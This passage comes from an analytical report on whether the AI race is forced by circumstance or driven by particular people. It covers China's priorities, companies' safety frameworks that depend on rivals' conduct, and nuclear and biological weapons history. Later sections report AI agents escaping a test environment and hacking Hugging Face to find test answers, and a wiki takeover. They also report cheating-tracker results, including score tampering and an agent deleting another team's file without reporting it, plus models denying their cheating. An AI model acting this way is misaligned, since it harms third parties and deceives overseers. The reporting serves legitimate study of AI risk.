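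Official plans are not conclusive, because a government with a secret programme would be unlikely to announce it. They are better evidence of priorities than of intentions, since local officials and state banks follow them, and a state that wanted AGI above all would have trouble building it while telling everyone to automate factories. The absence of a huge computing project is stronger evidence, because such a project would need enormous quantities of chips and electricity, and somebody would probably notice.

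DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said they want AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but argues that the country has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. In April 2026 Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry were more focused on several other races, such as the race to make models efficient.

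The companies' budgets fit Chan's description better than their slogans do. Zhipu raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and share sale, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Several prominent ones believe that it will need a body and experience of the physical world, in which case a contest to build the biggest data centre is not a race to AGI. They include Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute devoted to AGI.

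The gap in computing power between the United States and China is large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison shows how far China is from the kind of facility American companies are investing in, although two sites can't give the ratio between the two countries' total computing power.

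China's restraint is hard to interpret. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with few advanced chips and less money. China's emphasis on practical uses may therefore reflect what it can do as much as what it wants, and it may still want to win a race with the United States. If so, the chip controls are part of the reason China is not racing, and their supporters can reasonably say the controls worked.

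### How a story can make itself true

The RAND game from earlier in the report shows when a story about a rival could matter. When the shared cost of disaster, c, was 3, the game was a stag hunt, and a country could expect to do better by holding back only if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Suppose American officials think the chance is 80%. Holding back is then worth 5 to them on average and accelerating is worth 4.6, so they hold back. If lobbyists persuade them that the chance is only 50%, holding back is worth 3.5 and accelerating 4, so they accelerate, although nothing in China has changed. The Chinese government notices and accelerates too, because that gives it 3 instead of 1. Both countries end up with 3 when they could have had 6, and the lobbyists can cite China's acceleration as proof that they were right.

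The claim that the winner takes everything has an even stronger effect. In the same example, coming first was worth 10 and coming second was worth 2. If lobbyists convince both governments that coming first is worth 20, each does better by accelerating even when it is certain that the other will hold back. The stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about China's intentions would no longer help.

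This can happen without anyone lying. The first person to describe the race may sincerely believe in it, and those who repeat it may only be reporting what everyone in Washington says. But the mechanism works only if restraint was possible. When c was 1, both countries accelerated whatever they believed about each other, so talk of a race made no difference. Blaming the race on the people who talked about it therefore assumes that the two governments feared disaster enough to hold back, or could have come to fear it that much.

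Actual events resemble the first half of this mechanism. The United States restricted chip sales in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted by using chips that complied with the rules and making models that needed less computing power. The Chinese government retaliated by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, as Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* recounts. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, which the company denied. UTS (2025) expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency afterward. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this process a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China might look for leverage elsewhere, including around Taiwan.

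According to Phenomenal World (2025), the chip controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. This is hard to establish because nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited Nvidia chips, and China was trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology well before 2022. The controls probably made that effort more urgent.

The second half of the mechanism, in which China joins the race to superintelligence because Americans believe in it, has not visibly happened. Four years after the first controls, Beijing's plans still focus on industry. The race story has more clearly damaged cooperation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line made things very hard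 for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One conversation is slight evidence, but it shows how a sentence written for Americans can weaken people arguing for caution in another country.

In June 2026 the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge published a collection of essays warning that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself true. The framing's most important effect on catastrophic risk may be inside the United States. If Congress declines to regulate AI because it fears China, and an American company then cuts its safety testing, the risk is the same whether or not the Chinese threat was real. In separate clips from Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, says that the United States cannot lose the "AI arms race", and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that China is "trailing substantially".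 If Bessent is right, the United States has more time for caution than Burgum's warning implies.

### A made race or a given one

Both governments softened their tone in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details; in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in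 the written statements released after the talks.

Talks like these don't settle whether the race was ever real, because rivals also negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arms in 1972, during the Cold War. The United States and China also don't appear to have agreed to develop anything more slowly. But the talks do count against the bleakest view, that neither government would ever see a reason to coordinate.

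Several kinds of evidence could separate a race that circumstances forced on the two countries from one that particular people created:

| Evidence | If circumstances forced the race | If particular people created it |
|---|---|---|
| China's conduct before the 2022 chip controls | The state was already pushing for AGI | Any push came later, in response |
| American policy under different leaders | Much the same | Changes with the president's advisers |
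| What China does with more advanced chips | Trains the largest possible models | Spreads AI through industry as before |
| China's response to American restraint that it can verify | Speeds up to take the lead | Holds back too |

On the first test, the evidence suggests that people created the race, because China wanted to lead in AI before 2022 but there has been no sign, then or since, of a state push for AGI. The second test gives a mixed result. Chip policy changed a good deal between Biden and Trump, but both presidents treated China as the main rival. It looks as if the rivalry arose from circumstances and that advisers decided what the two countries would compete over.

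Sales of H200 chips may soon provide evidence on the third test by helping to show whether Chinese companies have been unwilling to race or only unable to. But they won't prove much about the state, since a company may train a huge model simply because its customers want a better one. Intelligence files would be more revealing, as satellite photographs were when they helped to end the missile scare of the 1950s. If the files show that American officials had evidence of a Chinese AGI project before companies began describing one, the case against the companies will be much weaker.

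The last test is the most informative, and nobody has run it. The United States could limit the training of its largest models for a fixed period, let Chinese inspectors verify the limit, and see how China responded. Because the United States appears to be well ahead in computing power, a short trial would hurt it less than it would hurt a country with a narrow lead. But a government that already believes it is in a race is unlikely to run this test, so the belief may persist partly because it goes untested.

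## Whether companies keep safety commitments under competition

Most frontier AI companies have published commitments about what they will do if their models become dangerous. If competition dominates their decisions, these commitments should become weaker and more alike as rivals advance. If each company's character matters more, a careful company should stay careful whatever its rivals do, and the gap between it and careless companies should last for years.

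The test is rough, because laws, investors and opinions about the danger have changed as competition has grown, and some of the promises were vague from the start.

### Clauses about rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted the first policy tying each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks. Between October 2024 and April 2025, these three companies and Meta all issued safety rules that took their rivals into account.

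| Company | Earlier promise | Later condition about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | October 2024: may require weaker safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: hold a model back, or add further checks, if safeguards are not ready | February 2025: adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
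| Meta | None published | February 2025: a model crosses the threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models with "medium" risk or less after safeguards | April 2025: may lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. The *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to confirm rigorously that a rival has developed or released such a system before lowering its own safeguards in that area. Even then, OpenAI may lower them only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause. Their objection is understandable, because a company that promises only to be safer than its least careful competitor lets that competitor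 set the standard. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the condition holds.

xAI fits the pattern less well because it had promised so little. It published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline in May for a final version, and finished in August, a month after releasing Grok 4.

Four companies that disagree on much, including whether to give their models away, made their precautions depend on what other developers do, all within about six months. This is close to what a structural explanation predicts. But the timing is partly due to a promise sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. The companies also read each other's documents and hire each other's staff, so some of the similarity may come from copying.

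### How much a rival's carelessness excuses

The reasoning behind these clauses is about marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what others are already causing. For some dangers, this added risk hardly shrinks when everyone else is careless, though it seems obvious that it would.

Suppose five companies each run a system that has an independent 1% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe if its safeguards are strong, and a 3% chance if they are weak. If all five have strong safeguards, the total risk is 4.9%, and one company that weakens its safeguards raises it to 6.8%. If the other four have already weakened theirs, the total is 12.4%, and the last company raises it to 14.1% by doing the same. A company that weakens its safeguards therefore adds almost as much risk when the others have weak safeguards (1.8 percentage points) as when they have strong ones (1.9).

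The marginal argument is fairly good for misuse, such as building biological weapons, but poor for systems that could cause a disaster on their own. Someone who wants help with such a weapon will go to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so once a capable, unguarded model is available, guarding another protects few people. OpenAI's clause covers both kinds of risk, since the areas OpenAI tracks include AI that improves itself.

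### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore weakened its promise because it expected competitive pressure, so the change is not a clear case of a company giving way after a rival had moved.

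Anthropic says its old policy did not depend on whether other developers did the same. This somewhat overstates the change, because the company had already added an exception in October 2024.

Company representatives were blunter in the press. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider that blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

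A company that simply wanted to be free of an expensive promise would say the same. One detail suggests that Anthropic meant it. An appendix to the policy sets out when the company would still delay development:

- It has or will soon have a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
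- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

In the race models, a developer loses little by being cautious in these two situations, when it has a long lead and when its rivals also hold back. A company using competition purely as an excuse would have little reason to write down when the excuse no longer applies. But Anthropic will judge for itself whether either situation exists, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. In April 2026 it also clarified, in the version history of its policy, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as it would be without any policy.

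The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI lab's promises could be trusted.

In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. Its signatories say the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, led the effort. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. A co-founder of xAI and several technologists who want AI to develop faster also signed.

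This is mostly an agential charge, about one company's hypocrisy and its wish to "amass power". The word "quietly" seems unfair, because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation. The charge of racing is harder to answer. In its defence, Anthropic argued in February that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research and promote the public benefit. If that is right, every leading developer is in the same position, and the signatories have blamed the one that talks about it most. But the defence depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors, and it is weaker now that the company has made its most burdensome precautions conditional on what those competitors do.

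### Other reasons to promise less

Competition is only one possible cause of these revisions. There is little sign that Anthropic promised less because it had come to think AI was less dangerous, since its chief executive called for slower development seven months after the change. But it had lost confidence in its tests. In the post announcing the new policy, Anthropic says that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. These tests don't show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company without rivals would have had trouble with the tests too, though it could have waited for the trial.

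Anthropic also found that its highest safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. It cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft by the most capable states, which says the necessary security is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. A company with no competitors would face the same obstacle.

Regulation could strengthen or weaken companies' safety commitments. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less. However, Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, and in May 2026 OpenAI published one too, for the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. Avoiding fines is therefore probably not the main reason for the looser wording in their voluntary policies. Regulation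 can also make companies' commitments similar for reasons unrelated to competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' own frameworks became a foundation for rules in California, New York and Europe. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed with the White House in September 2026 may add to the similarity.

Investor pressure is harder to rule out as a cause. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, the day after the critics' statement, and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. Few shareholders would welcome a promise to stop training new models, even if the company had no competitors, although competitors give them somewhere else to put their money. Investor pressure would still be a structural cause, but an agreement among developers to slow down would not remove it.

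Some safety commitments may never have been firm enough to break. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post, says roughly that the new framework isn't much of a commitment, and criticizes OpenAI for specifying so little about the level of assurance it would require. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. If those reports are accurate, OpenAI's safety practices had weakened before it revised the framework.

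Anthropic's record suggests that a written policy can have some force. The company says its rules led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, at reasonable cost. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It kept the promises it could afford and withdrew one that might have made it lose its place at the frontier. Competition would produce this pattern, but so would any organisation that cares about safety, though not enough to give up its main business.

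### OpenAI stops some of its training

The clearest evidence against a purely structural account came six months after Anthropic's revision. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI also determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack.

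OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. The company estimated that closer monitoring of its models would require extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computing power being monitored, and it acknowledged "great cost and delays". Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety.

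OpenAI was evidently able to slow down for at least a couple of weeks without waiting for its rivals to agree. Earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could do this without help from regulators.

It is unclear how much this shows about character. The victims were companies that could sue, and an operator whose software has just broken into five other organisations would probably switch some of it off even if it cared nothing about extinction. The incentive to stop before a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders is much weaker. OpenAI's written rules may also have mattered, since they required safeguards during development for any Critical model. But OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and in mid-August it was still promising to do so.

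The delay was short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would have on release. By mid-November, an outside firm was publishing test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it, so a company can become more careful about training without becoming more open about accidents.

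### Differences that last

Expert grades suggest that competition has not erased the differences between companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has experts grade the companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In December 2024 Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI had a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI and Meta were still no higher than a D. The same three companies led both times, and their grades rose under much the same market pressure.

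That is good evidence that companies have room to choose. But the index gives credit for many things, such as publishing information and protecting whistleblowers, that are much easier than accepting a delay. In the July 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people, so the companies differed little on the question closest to catastrophic risk. This may be why the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, could sign the statement against Anthropic even though the institute's graders had repeatedly ranked the company first.

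Newer evidence comes from tests of the models themselves. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method, in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

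| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI, now part of SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences in the companies' ethics can't fully explain these results, even though OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Google's two models are 55 percentage points apart, and the better one is only about 7 points behind OpenAI's. Google's leaders and competitors were the same for both. Flash is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models, so the difference may come from size, newer training methods, or how much effort Google put into fixing this particular fault.

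OpenAI's result is also hard to attribute to the company's character. It had the lowest cheating rate in December, but its agents had produced the year's most notorious case of cheating in July, when they hacked Hugging Face. They were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The company may have learned from the experience. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks that same month and found that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Some of that similarity probably comes from the technology, since developers everywhere train models by rewarding results.

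A company still decides whether to release a model that cheats in half of its test runs. To use the tracker as evidence about companies, we would want to know what each developer knew before release and what it would have lost by waiting. A few more years of results would also help, because a steady gap between companies across several generations of models would be much harder to explain by the quirks of one product.

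### A secret that two rivals kept

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They also said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

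Both companies like to publicise what their models discover, so they gave up publicity by keeping quiet. They also seem to have judged the danger case by case. In July, Anthropic had published an attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures that nobody was using yet.

Withholding the methods was an easy test of restraint under competition, though. Publishing them would have endangered the companies' own systems and customers and sold few subscriptions. Security researchers also customarily warn the people responsible for a system before revealing how to break it. The National Security Agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report in early December. The joint statement announced no pause.

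The episode is better evidence that two fierce competitors can coordinate when their interests align. It also shows the limits of secrecy, because if two companies found such weaknesses independently, a third may find them soon. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also argued that month, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside a few laboratories.

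### What 272 experts thought of competition

A large survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives another view of how much competition matters. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 people recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

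The experts rated the severity of only those of the 24 risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than human extinction.

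"Competitive dynamics" meant developers or states rushing to build and use AI for advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
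| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most relevant to structure and agency. The experts gave competition and concentrated power about the same chance of causing a catastrophe, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. But they expected sensible measures to cut the danger from competition by more than half and the danger from concentrated power by about two-fifths. Taken at face value, this means they thought it would be easier to reduce competition than to spread power more widely. But the experts weren't told what the measures were, so those rating different risks may have imagined quite different policies.

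The ranking can't show that competition is the main driver, because the risks on the list overlap. An expert who imagined a rushed release that led to a cyberattack could have put it under any of three headings. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. When respondents could name three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, power centralisation came second, and competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

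The experts rated the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly all the risks. But Saeri and colleagues doubt that voluntary action will be enough while competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage.

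## Whether another actor would step in if one stopped

Leaders of AI companies often say that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the same thing. If this claim about replaceability is true, removing particular people would leave the danger roughly unchanged. Nobody can rerun the last ten years without OpenAI, but people have given up or refused dangerous work before, and in some cases we know who took their place.

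### The bomb that Germany was not building

In 1940 the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote the memorandum that started Britain's atomic bomb programme. Frisch later gave as reasons that Britain was at war and that some German scientists had very probably had the same idea. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) finds that many scientists in the British and American programmes shared this motive.

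Germany had a nuclear programme, and in April 1942 its physicists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it used up, three months before the Americans did. But they did not use the result to ask for a much larger effort, and they never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Soviet project had about 20 scientists in 1943. If the United States had stopped in 1942, probably nobody would have had a bomb before the war ended.

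Ord thinks the fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what people knew, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter in 1939 urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. By then the American project had helped create a real competitor in the Soviet Union. Soviet spies had copied much of the work, and Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945.

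In the development of the atomic bomb, it mattered less who thought of the chain reaction than who persuaded the American government to act on it. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. Once news of fission spread in January 1939, three other physicists had the same idea within about a week of each other, and one of them published it. But the American programme made little progress for almost three years under Lyman Briggs, who filed away a crucial British report without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both of them lobbied Washington. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the programme in the next three years as it had in the previous three.

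Ord believes that individuals may have moved the date of the first atomic bomb by a year or more, though he warns that his list of influential people is subjective and favours those whose effects are easy to see. Germany's case supports his view. Someone was bound to think of the chain reaction, but a government would spend heavily on it only if somebody argued for it, and nobody made that argument in Germany.

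### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that in March General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Americans tested a bomb seven months later. The project employed about one American in a thousand at its peak, and Rotblat's departure made no visible difference to its progress.

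Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, so their reasons for staying are more informative than their reasons for joining. According to Rotblat, the most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some were afraid of harming their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. The project no longer depended on the race with Germany that had brought them together.

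The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. But Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the head of the British team had reasons to push him out, as Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*. Groves worried that foreign scientists would take secrets home, and Rotblat had refused to become a British or American citizen. If Brown is right, the project may not have lost anyone purely for moral reasons.

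Rotblat's departure shows only that the Manhattan Project could replace one person. If fifty of the leading physicists had left with him, the bomb might not have been ready before Japan surrendered.

### Why nobody has given the bomb up together

After the Second World War, the United States offered to give up its bombs if every country accepted international control. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, proposed an international authority that would own the materials and plants needed for nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban before controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

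Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that there were more than enough causes for the Baruch Plan to fail. The plan called for a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave anything up. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a threat to the Soviet Union. Many American officials also expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little need to compromise. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they never considered concessions on the central parts of the proposal.

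Stalin was at least as unwilling as Truman to give up the bomb. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he approved a call for international inspection in November 1946, while his crash programme to build a bomb continued. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either.

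A more skilful negotiator than Baruch would therefore probably have failed too. It is harder to say what a different Soviet leader would have done. Almost anyone in Stalin's position would have worried about foreign inspectors, but Stalin also seems to have had little fear of an arms race, and another leader might have feared one more.

Countries have since had eight decades to reconsider. In *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in* (2026), Rendall offers two reasons why most nuclear powers have kept their weapons. The first is that when the bomb was new and easiest to control, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. By the time they agreed, governments had built their defences around it. The second, which Rendall gives in a summary of the article, is that people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, although a nuclear war would be far worse. Leaders and citizens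 today get most of the benefit, while later generations bear much of the risk.

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4% and may well decide disarmament is not worth the trouble. Over a century, the risk is 63%. Each president can make the same calculation, so replacing one with another changes little. Rendall thinks AI could follow this pattern if each new model brings large profits and only a small additional chance of disaster.

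Another actor does not always step in when one stops. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990, as apartheid was ending and the threats on its borders were fading. None of its neighbours then built nuclear weapons.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended the American programme to develop them for attack. The State Department's official history describes this as a unilateral decision. Even in the middle of the Cold War, the United States lost little by giving up these weapons, because it could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Cheap biological weapons were also more useful to poorer countries than to a superpower.

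The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and could have made the same choice. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) recounts that it instead decided, at about the same time, to establish a large programme using new biotechnology. It signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972 and broke it for nearly two decades. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the work took place at five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that claimed to do civilian research. When Britain and the United States complained in 1990, Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, took the programme's written denial to the deputy foreign minister. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), the deputy minister replied that he knew "none of what is written here is true".

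There is little reason to think the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme because the Americans had ended theirs, although it looks like a case of one country stepping in when another stopped. Alibek later said he had believed the Americans were still working on such weapons in secret. If his superiors thought so too, they were competing with a programme that no longer existed, and inspections might have helped.

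Nixon's decision to close the US biological weapons programme reduced the danger even though the Soviet Union continued its own. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The closure removed the chance of a similar accident at a weapons plant in the United States, and nobody has shown that the Soviet Union gained any lasting advantage. The two governments were in the same rivalry and had broadly similar options, so their opposite choices are evidence that decisions by particular leaders can matter.

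### A vaccine that nobody else finished

Both kinds of weapon spread to several countries, but restraint may last with other technologies. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by the researcher Katja Grace, lists technologies that people have held back despite strong reasons to develop them, including human cloning, some kinds of geoengineering, and vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that causes sore throats and can lead to fatal heart disease. Grace says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

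The trouble began with a small trial in the 1960s, in which a few vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, the disease doctors hoped to prevent. In 1979, the FDA issued a rule against older products containing the bacterium. It revoked the rule in 2005, partly because people saw it as an obstacle to new vaccines. "Ban" may therefore be slightly too strong, but American trials in people largely stopped for about thirty years.

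Any other rich country could have gone ahead, but none brought a vaccine to market in that time. The bacterium has many strains, which makes a vaccine hard to design, and most of the people it kills live in poor countries and could not have paid much. One regulator's caution was enough to hold back the vaccine because hardly anyone was competing to make it. AI companies expect enormous profits, so a scare in one country would be much less likely to stop them all.

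Restraint can also lead to deaths. In this case, if a vaccine would have prevented even a tenth of the deaths, each decade of delay resulted in about 500,000 avoidable deaths.

### Founders who added competitors

OpenAI began with an argument that Sam Altman emailed to Elon Musk in May 2015. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public through *Musk v. OpenAI*, Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

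Private emails from before Altman and Musk quarrelled are better evidence of their motives than what either has said since. But Altman was asking for help from a rich man who already feared Google, so he had reason to stress that fear. Musk's own fear seems to have been sincere. In a February 2016 email that also came out in the case, he said that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him extreme mental stress.

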